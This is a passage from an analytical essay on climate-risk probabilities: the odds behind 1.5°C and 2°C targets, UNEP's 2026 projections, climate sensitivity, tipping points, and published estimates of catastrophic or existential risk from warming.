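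The Committee designed its path in 2008 for even odds, and those odds later seemed to improve although the path had not changed. In *The IPCC Report and the UK 2050 target* (2014), the Committee noted that the IPCC now associated a "likely" chance (two-thirds) of staying below 2°C with cutting global emissions by 40 to 70 percent between 2010 and 2050. The Committee's own path cut them by 55 to 60 percent, in the middle of that range. The match is rough, because a cut by 2050 does not determine how much the world emits before then. Still, the Committee concluded that its target looked appropriate, and it did not have to decide whether it wanted even odds or better ones.

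### Why 1.5°C has lower odds than 2°C

In 2022 the IPCC sorted more than a thousand modelled pathways into classes defined by odds. The four strictest are these:

| Class | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | More than a 50% chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, and at most a 67% chance of exceeding it at any time this century |
| C2 | More than a 50% chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, but more than a 67% chance of exceeding it earlier |
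| C3 | More than a 67% chance of staying below 2°C all century |
| C4 | More than a 50% chance of staying below 2°C all century |

C1 contains the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot", where limited means by up to about 0.1°C. Despite this wording, a pathway can have a two-thirds chance of temporarily passing 1.5°C at its peak and still belong to C1. The IPCC's main class for 2°C is stricter, requiring a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C throughout.

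The odds set for 1.5°C are lower than those for 2°C mostly because of feasibility. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC found that none of the pathways modellers had submitted had more than a 66 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout the century. If it had required the same odds as for 2°C, no pathway would have qualified. Someone could also defend the difference by citing the Paris Agreement, in which governments commit to "holding" warming well below 2°C but only to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Neither reason concerns safety, and if 1.5°C is the safer limit, accepting a lower chance of staying below it gives up some of the protection it offers.

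Schleussner and colleagues (2022) argue in *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement climate objectives* that a two-thirds chance of staying below the upper limit is not enough. Governments had earlier agreed to hold warming "below 2°C", which analysts read as a "likely" chance, at least 66 percent. In Paris, governments strengthened the phrase to "well below 2°C". If the old phrase meant "likely", the argument goes, the stronger one should mean the next step up the IPCC's scale, "very likely", which is 90 percent.

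This fits what governments signed better than C3 does, since C3 pathways have the same odds that analysts demanded before Paris. But the argument still depends on wording. It assumes that "below 2°C" means a 66 percent chance of staying under that limit, an interpretation that came from analysts. "Well below" could also refer to the temperature rather than the odds, and the natural response would then be to keep the two-thirds chance and lower the limit.

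Germany's environmental advisory council, the SRU, calculated a national carbon budget from a global one that gave a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. Germany's share, in proportion to its population, was 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court compared this budget with the emissions that the Climate Protection Act of 2019 allowed up to 2030 and found that less than a billion tonnes would remain for all later years. It ruled the Act partly unconstitutional because it postponed so much of the effort that people after 2030 might have to give up much of their freedom to meet the limit. The Court required Parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030.

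The advisers selected the temperature, the 67 percent odds and the way of dividing the budget among countries. The Court used the result as a serious estimate, without deciding that the constitution requires 67 percent. It said that lawmakers had to take the budget into account, but that the budget involved too much uncertainty and too many value judgements to serve as an exact legal limit.

Lowering the limit to 1.75°C is stricter than raising the chance of staying below 2°C to 90 percent. In Forster's 2026 table, the budget for a 67 percent chance is 390 billion tonnes at 1.7°C and 550 billion at 1.8°C, so at 1.75°C it is about 470 billion. A 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C allows 600 billion. A reader who sees only the percentages would think that Schleussner and colleagues had proposed a stricter target than the SRU.

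### The 2026 benchmark

Until 2026, UNEP measured progress towards 1.5°C against pathways with no or limited overshoot. In October of that year, its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* replaced this benchmark with the lowest overshoot that UNEP considered achievable. According to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, UNEP had concluded that the most stringent pathways from the time of the Paris Agreement were no longer feasible.

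On the new path, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a 66 percent chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Following this path would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18 percent between 2025 and 2030 and by 45 percent by 2035. National pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. The 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that much can be removed.

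Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on the report and was also one of Schleussner's co-authors, explains that UNEP chose the path by looking for pathways that keep the overshoot as small and short as possible within certain "guardrails" (Rogelj 2026). Wind, solar, hydro, nuclear and underground CO2 storage could grow in the near term only in line with current trends and planned projects. Other guardrails limit CO2 storage and the demand for bioenergy, and protect biodiversity and food supplies. Some of the guardrails address harm that cutting emissions might do, but none limits the chance of dangerous warming.

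The peak temperature quoted for an emissions path depends on the odds attached to it. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the lowest achievable peak at about 1.7°C with a 50 percent likelihood, which sounds slightly better than UNEP's range. In Forster's table, a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.7°C allows 500 billion tonnes and a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.8°C allows 550 billion, so the two descriptions could easily apply to almost the same path.

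Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP considers its new scenario still aligned with the Paris temperature goal. The claim holds up well for 2°C. A path with a two-thirds chance of peaking below 1.8°C emits less than Forster's budget for a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, so it would pass the test that Schleussner and colleagues proposed, at least if TCRE is the only uncertainty. Nobody needed to choose 90 percent, because those odds follow from aiming at a lower temperature.

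The change in the 1.5°C benchmark shows how little the percentages constrained anyone. The new benchmark keeps the familiar odds of two-thirds and one-half but allows a higher peak temperature than the previous pathways, which Rogelj notes peaked at about 1.6°C. He also warns that the gap between pledges and the benchmark for 2035 has narrowed only because the benchmark got worse. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that cannot meet the required failure rate. UNEP has no such power over the world economy, so when the old path became unreachable, it looked for the best one left.

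The two-thirds figure is therefore poor evidence of how much danger anyone thought acceptable. Analysts took it from the IPCC's vocabulary, lowered it to one-half where the models could not meet it, and kept both figures when the peak had to rise. The British 1 percent has a better claim to be a safety standard, because the Committee started with an outcome it considered extremely dangerous and asked how unlikely that outcome should be.

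## The chance of extreme warming under current policies

UNEP projected in October 2026 that warming could reach 2.8°C this century under current policies and keep rising afterwards, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). Meeting national pledges would lower this only slightly. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports 2.7°C if governments meet their unconditional pledges and 2.6°C if they also meet their conditional ones, which typically depend on foreign money. The figure would fall to 2.1°C only if they met their long-term net-zero targets as well.

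| Scenario | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Pledges carried out | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6–2.7°C |
| Pledges and net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

Projected warming under countries' pledges rose partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement, which removed its pledge, and partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. The US exit accounts for a small part of the increase. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that removing the US targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C.

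The range of possible warming is also wider under current policies than under a carbon budget. By UNEP's rule of thumb, five years of CO2 emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. That rate, continued until 2100, would add 1.5°C to the 1.37°C that humans have already caused. A world that kept to the 67 percent budget for 2°C would have only about half a degree of CO2 warming still to come. If a tonne of CO2 causes more warming than expected, temperatures would therefore exceed the estimate by much more on the current path.

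### Which percentile the 2.8°C is

The 2.8°C figure is probably higher than the middle estimate, though readers naturally take it for the middle estimate because news reports mostly give it without odds. UNEP has usually quoted the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* gives those odds for the 1.9°C figure in the 2025 edition. UNEP's summary of the 2026 edition, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also uses 66 percent for peak warming in its scenarios for meeting the Paris goals.

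OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) also gives 66 percent for the 2.6°C under pledges, but describes it as the chance that temperatures will rise by 2.6°C. This could mean a two-thirds chance of at least that much warming, which would put the median above 2.6°C. Given UNEP's past practice, it much more likely means a two-thirds chance of at most 2.6°C.

A 66 percent chance of staying below 2.8°C implies median warming of about 2.55°C, while a 66 percent chance of exceeding 2.8°C would imply a median of about 3.1°C. Both estimates use the spread that Climate Action Tracker has published for its own projection.

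The lower reading also fits a figure that UNEP published seven weeks earlier. Its September report, *Limiting Overshoot*, gave 2.6°C for current policies, according to *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years,’* (Borenstein, 2026). That is 0.2°C below the October figure, but the September figure is most likely a median, in which case the two reports give nearly the same projection at different probabilities.

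Climate Action Tracker, a research project whose partners include Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, quotes medians. NewClimate Institute (2024) described the project's 2.7°C estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. The estimate fell to 2.6°C in 2025, which Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* attributes "largely" to a change in the project's method. It returned to 2.7°C in November 2026, mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections of existing policies. The 2025 estimate of 2.6°C matches UNEP's September figure, and both are close to the median implied by UNEP's 2.8°C.

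Small revisions like these have little to do with what governments did that year. According to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition to 2.8°C in the 2025 edition, and 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method.

### The odds of passing 2, 3, 3.5 and 4°C

Few published estimates give the probability of exceeding a particular level of warming under current policies. The most useful ones come from Climate Action Tracker's 2024 update, which put the chance of passing 3°C by 2100 at 33 percent and the chance of passing 3.6°C at 10 percent (Common Dreams, 2024). Those odds should still be roughly right for the tracker's 2026 projection, which has the same median of 2.7°C and the same charted range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

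A log-normal curve fits both published odds well. The table uses it to fill in the other temperatures, and applies the same proportional spread to UNEP's scenarios, assuming that UNEP's headline figures are 66 percent levels. The IPCC row covers the 2021 report's intermediate scenario, which resembles the current path. For that scenario, the IPCC's best estimate for 2081–2100 was 2.7°C, with a "very likely" range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

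| Projection (mostly author's arithmetic) | Median | Passing 2°C | Passing 3°C | Passing 3.5°C | Passing 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, current policies | 2.55°C | 85% | 24% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 2.7°C | 90% | 33% | 13% | 4% |
| IPCC, intermediate scenario | 2.7°C | 97% | 25% | 5% | 0.6% |
| UNEP, all pledges | 2.35°C | 77% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| UNEP, pledges and net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 42% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

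In all the projections, warming under current policies is very likely to pass 2°C and very unlikely to pass 4°C. But their estimates of the chance of passing 4°C differ sevenfold, even where their medians are the same.

The gap arises partly because the IPCC's scenario fixes the amount of CO2 in the air, which leaves out the possibility that forests and oceans absorb less of it than expected. The IPCC's figures are also averages over 2081–2100, when the planet would be about 0.1°C cooler than in 2100. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the whole gap, and the rest comes from how much uncertainty each group of modellers assumes.

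The British Committee on Climate Change wanted the chance of 4°C of warming to be less than 1 percent. The current path would meet that criterion under the IPCC's spread, but the chance would be four times the limit under Climate Action Tracker's. A government that wrote the criterion into law would have to specify whose model to use.

Mistaking UNEP's 2.8°C for a median would similarly raise the estimated chance of passing 4°C from 2.5 to 6 percent. Even the revision of Climate Action Tracker's median from 2.6 to 2.7°C raises the estimate from about 3 to more than 4 percent, although the world's policies had barely changed.

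The Polish outlet Geekweek (2026) reported that experts put the risk of passing 3.4°C at 10 percent. The UNEP row of the table implies about the same risk, so the figure is plausible, but the table does not rely on it because Geekweek did not name the experts. Climate Action Tracker's projection implies a risk closer to one in six.

These odds affect what a revealed-preference argument about AI could claim. Under current policies, governments have roughly a 90 percent chance of missing their 2°C limit and perhaps a 1 to 4 percent chance of reaching 4°C. If their conduct reveals any tolerance for disaster, the chance of reaching 4°C is a better measure of it than the chance of missing 2°C.

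### Climate sensitivity and the upper tail

Climate sensitivity is the largest scientific cause of the tail. A doubling of CO2 traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it radiates that much more heat into space. If each degree of warming releases another 1.3 watts per square metre, warming stops at 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1°C.

The 1.3 is uncertain, mainly because of clouds. If warming thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, the planet sheds less heat for each degree it warms. Suppose the true value could be half a watt higher or lower. At 1.8 watts the planet warms by 2.2°C, which is 0.9°C less than at 1.3, and at 0.8 watts it warms by 5°C, which is 1.9°C more. So even a symmetrical uncertainty about the feedbacks gives a lopsided uncertainty about the warming.

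For a long time scientists had trouble ruling out very high climate sensitivity. In 2013 the IPCC judged that sensitivity was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C and "very unlikely" (at most a 10 percent chance) to exceed 6°C. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. The IPCC relied heavily on the same kinds of evidence in 2021.

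| Assessment | 66% range | 90% range | Chance of more than 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Not given | Up to 10% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C | Under 1% (author's arithmetic) |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C | About 1% (author's arithmetic) |

Much of the evidence against the highest sensitivities came from past climates. If the planet were extremely sensitive, the low CO2 and large ice sheets of the last ice age should have made it colder than the evidence suggests. A sensitivity of 6°C would have to fit the ice age, the modern temperature record and the observed behaviour of clouds all at once, and few combinations of errors in the data would allow that.

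The narrowing depends on those errors being largely independent. If one mistake affects several lines of evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sherwood and colleagues tested less favourable assumptions, some of which raised the top of the 90 percent range to 5.7°C. The IPCC's slightly wider range partly allows for such shared errors.

High climate sensitivity also takes time to have its full effect, because the deep ocean absorbs heat for centuries. This delay is longest in the cases where the eventual warming is greatest, so the distribution of warming by 2100 has a shorter upper tail than the distribution of eventual warming.

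### The case for a higher sensitivity

In 2025 James Hansen, formerly of NASA, and colleagues argued in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* that climate sensitivity is about 4.5°C. Their argument relies on changes in air pollution. In 2020 new rules cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent, and the oceans under busy shipping lanes then absorbed more sunlight. They estimate that the change added about half a watt per square metre of heating, averaged over the globe.

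If sulphur particles were reflecting that much sunlight, they must also have offset more of the warming from greenhouse gases, leaving less net heating over the past century than the IPCC assumed. Since the planet still warmed by the observed amount, it must be more sensitive to each watt of heating.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the shipping rules had an effect of half a watt. Several other research groups estimated between 0.1 and 0.2 watts, which would make the argument much weaker. The record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 don't show which estimate is right, because a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, contributed to them. The ice-age evidence also counts against the argument. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues took better account of where the ice-age oceans had cooled and got a best estimate of 2.9°C, with a 90 percent range of only 2.1 to 4.1°C.

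Other recent evidence for a higher sensitivity mostly raises the bottom of the range. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* that models with low sensitivity poorly reproduce the fast growth that satellites have measured in the amount of heat the Earth retains. This makes mild outcomes less likely without making 5 or 6°C much more likely.

Hansen's estimate lies inside the IPCC's 90 percent range, and a curve fitted to that range gives about a one-in-ten chance that sensitivity is 4.5°C or more. The odds therefore already include the possibility that he is right, and the dispute is over how much weight to give it. If a higher sensitivity raised Climate Action Tracker's median warming estimate by, say, 0.4°C, the chance of passing 4°C would rise from about 4 percent to 13 percent.

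### Carbon-cycle feedbacks

The feedbacks that carbon budgets allow for, such as thawing permafrost, also lengthen the tail, but only slightly. The IPCC estimates that they release 26 billion tonnes of CO2 per degree of warming, give or take 97 billion. On the current path there might be another 1.4°C of warming, which would release about 36 billion tonnes at the central estimate and 170 billion at the upper end. That would add 0.02 to 0.08°C to a tail that extends more than a degree above the median. These feedbacks would matter more if they were several times stronger than the IPCC's range allows, or if forests and oceans, which now take up about half of all CO2 emissions, began to lose their capacity to do so.

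Some of the danger from feedbacks falls outside the table altogether, since thawed permafrost goes on releasing carbon long after 2100.

### Uncertainty about future policy

Climate Action Tracker's odds describe uncertainty about the climate system and assume that current policies continue. The IPCC's odds likewise assume that the world follows its scenario. Neither set of odds includes the chance that governments will depart from the assumed path, although they almost certainly will over 75 years.

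Countries could do better or worse than their current policies. UNEP notes that wind and solar power have repeatedly outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, and Climate Action Tracker thinks global emissions could be about to peak. But Climate Action Tracker also says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are already rolling back their policies.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The weights and the 3.2°C are invented for illustration, and the spread around each median is the same as before.

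| Hypothetical future | Weight | Median warming | Chance of passing 2°C | Chance of passing 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments meet their net-zero targets | 40% | 1.9°C | 42% | 0.1% |
| Current policies continue | 50% | 2.55°C | 85% | 2.5% |
| Governments abandon many current policies | 10% | 3.2°C | 98% | 17% |
| All three combined | 100% | | 69% | 2.9% |

Including possible policy changes lowers the chance of passing 2°C from 85 to 69 percent, because these weights make progress more likely than retreat. But the chance of passing 4°C rises slightly, and more than half of that chance comes from the scenario in which governments give up, which is given a 10 percent probability. Changing that probability to 2 or 25 percent would greatly change the estimated chance of extreme warming, even with the same climate science.

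It also makes the odds harder to interpret as a risk that people face passively, because governments can lower the chance of 4°C even though they can't change climate sensitivity. According to the earlier table, just keeping all their pledges would more than halve that chance, while lowering the headline projection by only 0.2°C.

### The 10 percent chance of 6°C

A much more alarming estimate still circulates from the 2015 book *Climate Shock*, in which the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the world on course for roughly a 10 percent chance of more than 6°C of warming. Weitzman was already known for a theorem about how unlikely but extreme outcomes can dominate an economic analysis.

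The estimate starts from a concentration of 700 parts per million of CO2 equivalent, which counts the other greenhouse gases as if they were CO2. This figure came from the International Energy Agency's projections at the time. For climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, the estimate uses a log-normal curve fitted to the IPCC's 2013 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a median of about 2.6°C. Since 700 is 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings, the median eventual warming is 2.6 × 1.32 = 3.4°C. The curve gives an 11 percent chance of more than 6°C.

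It would be natural to assume that the better estimates of sensitivity have disposed of this. They have done surprisingly little by themselves. Although the IPCC's 2021 range is narrower, its best estimate of 3°C is higher than the middle of Wagner and Weitzman's curve, and at 700 parts per million the two changes nearly cancel:

| Concentration (CO2 equivalent) | Sensitivity estimate | Median eventual warming | Chance of eventually passing 6°C |
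|---|---|---|---|
| 700 ppm | *Climate Shock* | 3.4°C | 11% |
| 700 ppm | IPCC, 2021 | 4.0°C | 9% |
| 620 ppm | *Climate Shock* | 3.0°C | 6% |
| 620 ppm | IPCC, 2021 | 3.4°C | 4% |

(All but the first row are the author's arithmetic. About 620 parts per million corresponds to the total heating in 2100 in the IPCC's intermediate scenario.)

The lower CO2 concentration makes more difference. Governments have adopted climate policies since 2015 and clean energy has become cheaper, so analysts now expect less CO2 than Wagner and Weitzman did. With both updates, the chance of extreme warming falls from 11 to about 4 percent.

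The remaining 4 percent refers to the eventual temperature, assuming that concentrations stay at their 2100 level for centuries, until the oceans finish warming. Wagner and Weitzman's figure was never an estimate for this century, though people often quote it as one. On the curve fitted to Climate Action Tracker's odds, the chance of passing 6°C by 2100 is about one in 4,000. A fitted curve is unreliable that far out, but the true chance would have to be hundreds of times larger to reach 10 percent.

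Warming on the current-policies path continues after 2100. If people were still emitting large amounts of CO2 in the 2100s, the concentration would pass 620 parts per million and could reach the 700 that Wagner and Weitzman assumed. The eventual chance of 6°C of warming therefore depends mostly on decisions people have not yet made.

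## How bad extreme warming would be

The current path has perhaps a 1 to 4 percent chance of exceeding 4°C of warming, but researchers know much less about how 3 or 4°C would affect people than about the warming itself.

### Deaths, food and heat

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) assessed six global threats for the US government, including climate change, AI and nuclear war. It cites a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by mid-century, and a later projection of 529,000, with an upper limit of 736,000. Both projections stop around 2050, when the world would have warmed by only about 2°C on its current path. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) projects 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 if warming reaches about 4°C by 2100. That count covers the direct effects of temperature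 and leaves out war, floods and failed harvests. For comparison, infectious diseases killed about 14 million people in 2019 alone.

A much larger death toll would probably have to involve food shortages. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model of the top four maize regions in which the chance of losing more than 10 percent of production in a given year rises from 7 percent at 2°C to 86 percent at 4°C. A loss in six years out of seven amounts to a permanently smaller harvest, and farmers would respond by changing crops or planting elsewhere. Harvest failures in several major regions in the same year would be more dangerous. Estimates of the yearly chance of this, even in today's climate, range from 0.25 to 50 percent depending on the region and crop, which is too wide a range to plan on.

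Kemp and colleagues also project that by around 2070, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only 30 million people live in such heat now, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The projection assumes fast population growth and 2.8°C of warming, a level the current path would reach only around 2100. It also measures exposure to heat, and some of those people could move away or cool their homes.

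Researchers disagree about when heat makes a place uninhabitable partly because they use different limits for the human body. People cool themselves by sweating, but if the air is hot and humid enough, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would reach this limit at about 7°C of global warming. In later experiments, volunteers overheated at lower temperatures than Sherwood and Huber had assumed. Using this newer work, Willis and colleagues report that 4°C of warming could make large regions uninhabitable unless people adapt substantially.

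### Economic output

Economists often summarise damage with a formula that converts warming into a share of income. In the 2016 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, it is

share of world income lost = 0.236 percent × (warming in °C)²

This gives a loss of 2.1 percent at 3°C, 3.8 percent at 4°C and 8.5 percent at 6°C. Willis and colleagues report that most projections put the loss at 1 to 2 percent of world GDP in 2100, when the world economy would still be about 3.5 times larger than in 2023. Some recent studies give losses of 10 to 20 percent, and a few give more than 50 percent.

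Much of this disagreement is about whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth. If a hot year costs a country 1 percent of its harvest and the next harvest is normal, the loss stays at 1 percent of one harvest. If heat instead slows growth by half a percentage point every year, because businesses invest less or children miss school, the economy is 31 percent smaller after 75 years than it would have been. Economists have only a few decades of weather and income data to tell these cases apart, and they have to extrapolate to temperatures no modern economy has experienced. The newer studies also try to count more kinds of damage.

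Even under the pessimistic figures, average income would still rise, but more slowly. With 10 billion people and a 50 percent loss of GDP, output per person in 2100 would be about $21,000, compared with $15,000 in 2023 (author's arithmetic). Willis and colleagues suggest that output per person could fall below today's level, but on their GDP figures this would take a loss of about 65 percent.

World GDP, however, is a poor measure of catastrophe. Low-income countries have roughly 700 million people but produce less than 1 percent of world output, so their economies could collapse completely with little effect on world GDP. In some studies, developing countries lose as much as 64 percent of GDP at 2 to 3°C of warming.

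### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain point the melting continues even if the world stops warming.

Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025), in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, estimated the chance of triggering 16 tipping points. They ran a simple climate model to the year 2500, 5,000 times with different plausible settings, on an emissions scenario with median warming of 2.8°C in 2100. For each run, they also drew a threshold temperature for every tipping point from ranges that an earlier review compiled from more than 300 references. In their most conservative version, a tipping point counts as triggered only if the average temperature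 between 2400 and 2500 is above its threshold.

The chance of being triggered averaged 62 percent across the 16 systems and was above 50 percent for nine of them. The table gives some of the results, along with the earlier review's best estimates of threshold and duration.

| System | Threshold | Time to unfold | Chance of triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | About 2,000 years | 96% |
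| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | About 10,000 years | 93% |
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | About 10 years | Over 90% |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | About 100 years | 44% |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | About 50 years | 39% |
| East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5°C | At least 10,000 years | Under 10% |

These are high odds of starting changes, some of which would be very slow. Melting the ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would raise the sea by roughly 10 metres, but over thousands of years. The Atlantic circulation, which carries heat towards Europe, is less likely to tip but could shut down within a lifetime, which would disrupt farming on several continents.

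These results combine modelled warming with thresholds based largely on expert judgement. An older survey of experts implied a 34 percent chance that West Antarctica would cross its threshold by 2200 on a similar path. Deutloff and colleagues attribute most of the increase over that figure to newer evidence that the thresholds are low. Some of the increase is probably an artefact, since the curve they fitted for West Antarctica makes a threshold above 2.3°C less likely than the review did. Their climate model also gives more weight to very high climate sensitivities than the IPCC does.

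Tipping points could in theory cause runaway warming, but Deutloff and colleagues found little sign of this. In their model, carbon from the Amazon and thawing permafrost added a median of 0.13°C by 2100, and 0.59°C at the 95th percentile. They did not model other ways one system could tip another, such as meltwater from Greenland weakening the Atlantic circulation.

Economists have mostly left tipping points out of their damage estimates. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticizes policy studies using the DICE model for ignoring them, giving them negligible odds, or introducing them only at temperatures well above 2°C. It cites a calculation in which including them raised the estimated cost of each tonne of CO2 more than eightfold. Other studies found much smaller effects, so although the mild estimates are incomplete, we can't tell from the omission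 alone how far off they are.

### The dispute over collapse

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population within years or decades, together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They admit that the threshold is partly arbitrary.

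In the scenarios researchers describe, most of the deaths would come from how societies respond. For example, heat and drought could ruin harvests in several countries at once. Governments might then ban food exports, raising prices in countries that depend on imports and causing weak states there to begin to fail. War or disease could then spread the crisis to countries whose own harvests were fine. The 2007–2008 financial crisis similarly spread through connected systems. Climate change could also do its worst damage later, by leaving people too weak to recover from a separate disaster such as a nuclear war.

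In one simulation, very high CO2 concentrations break up the low clouds that shade the oceans, which adds about 8°C of warming. The concentration needed is about twice what the current path would produce by 2100, so this effect matters mainly if emissions rise sharply or continue for a long time.

Kemp and colleagues do not give a probability for any of this. Willis and colleagues use the same one-quarter threshold, which is about 2 billion deaths. They found no published study that suggests a mass-mortality event of that size, and no evidence of an indirect mechanism, such as a collapse of world food supplies, that would cause one. Bressler's figure of 83 million deaths is about 4 percent of the threshold.

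The disagreement is largely about how to interpret missing evidence. If hundreds of teams had looked for a path to 2 billion deaths and found none, that would be reassuring, but few have looked. Similarly, the essay *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that economic models that omit war and mass migration cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of collapse, but adds that this is no reason to think the likelihood is high.

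Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophe but argue that scientists and the public already overemphasize catastrophic scenarios, mainly citing one with extremely high emissions. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues maintain that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Both complaints can be true, because a researcher can assume implausibly high emissions and still study only crop yields or heat deaths, not whether states would survive.

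Kemp (2023) argues that for many ecological risks, the threat looks worse the more researchers learn. This is true of the damage expected at a given temperature. In the IPCC's latest assessment, all five of its broad "reasons for concern" reach "very high" risk somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C, compared with two in the previous assessment. But the chance of the highest temperatures has fallen, so the chance of catastrophe could have gone up or down.

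### Putting a number on existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000. This is his personal judgement, and he says it could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. The estimate includes any catastrophe that passes the point of no return within the century, even if the worst effects come later.

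Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, considers the risk lower. Warming above 6°C is less likely than researchers once thought, and Halstead argues that even extreme warming would not destroy global agriculture, although it would impose large costs on the poorest countries. Tipping points would not cause extinction either. The remaining existential risk is indirect, through routes such as war, and Halstead's best guess is that it is on the order of 1 in 100,000. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted the work.

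History gives some support to this view. Humans have lived through large changes in climate, and their ancestors survived in a world about 4°C warmer. This is better evidence against extinction than against collapse, since those ancestors did not depend on farms, trade or governments. Large farming societies appeared only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago.

A reader commenting on the summary objected that climate change could trigger wars over resources, and that this kind of reasoning cannot justify more than 99.9 percent confidence. The objection has some force against an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000, because Halstead has to be right about agriculture, tipping points and how little climate change adds to the risk of a devastating war. An error on any of these could mean the risk is many times higher. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in its *Climate change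 problem profile* that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to existential risk by worsening other existential risks.

In the RAND study, Willis and colleagues conclude that there is a "low, but not zero" probability that the warming now projected for 2050 or 2100 threatens civilisation or human existence worldwide, but they don't give a numerical estimate. They consider catastrophe likely for some local populations and ecosystems, particularly if nobody acts to reduce the risk. For AI, they call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and report little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They do give a figure for volcanic supereruptions, about one in 15,000 a year, because geologists have a record of past ones.

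| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutloff and colleagues | Triggering a tipping point, averaged over 16 | To 2500 | 62% | Modelled warming, judged thresholds |
| Willis and colleagues | Global threat to civilisation or human existence | To 2050 or 2100 | "Low, but not zero" | Judged from published studies |
| Kemp and colleagues | Loss of a quarter of humanity | Years or decades | None given | Review of possible causes |
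| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 | Judged |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe by indirect routes | Long term | About 1 in 100,000 | Judged |

In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) writes that whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk is a significant point of contention, and argues that some earlier work understated the case that it is.

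### From the chance of 4°C to the chance of catastrophe

Some researchers define catastrophe by temperature instead of estimating the harm warming would cause. UC San Diego's *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats* reports that Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan classed warming above 3°C as "catastrophic" and warming above 5°C as "unknown", which they took to imply existential threats. By that definition, the current path has about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe on Climate Action Tracker's odds, but the definition does not specify how many people would die.

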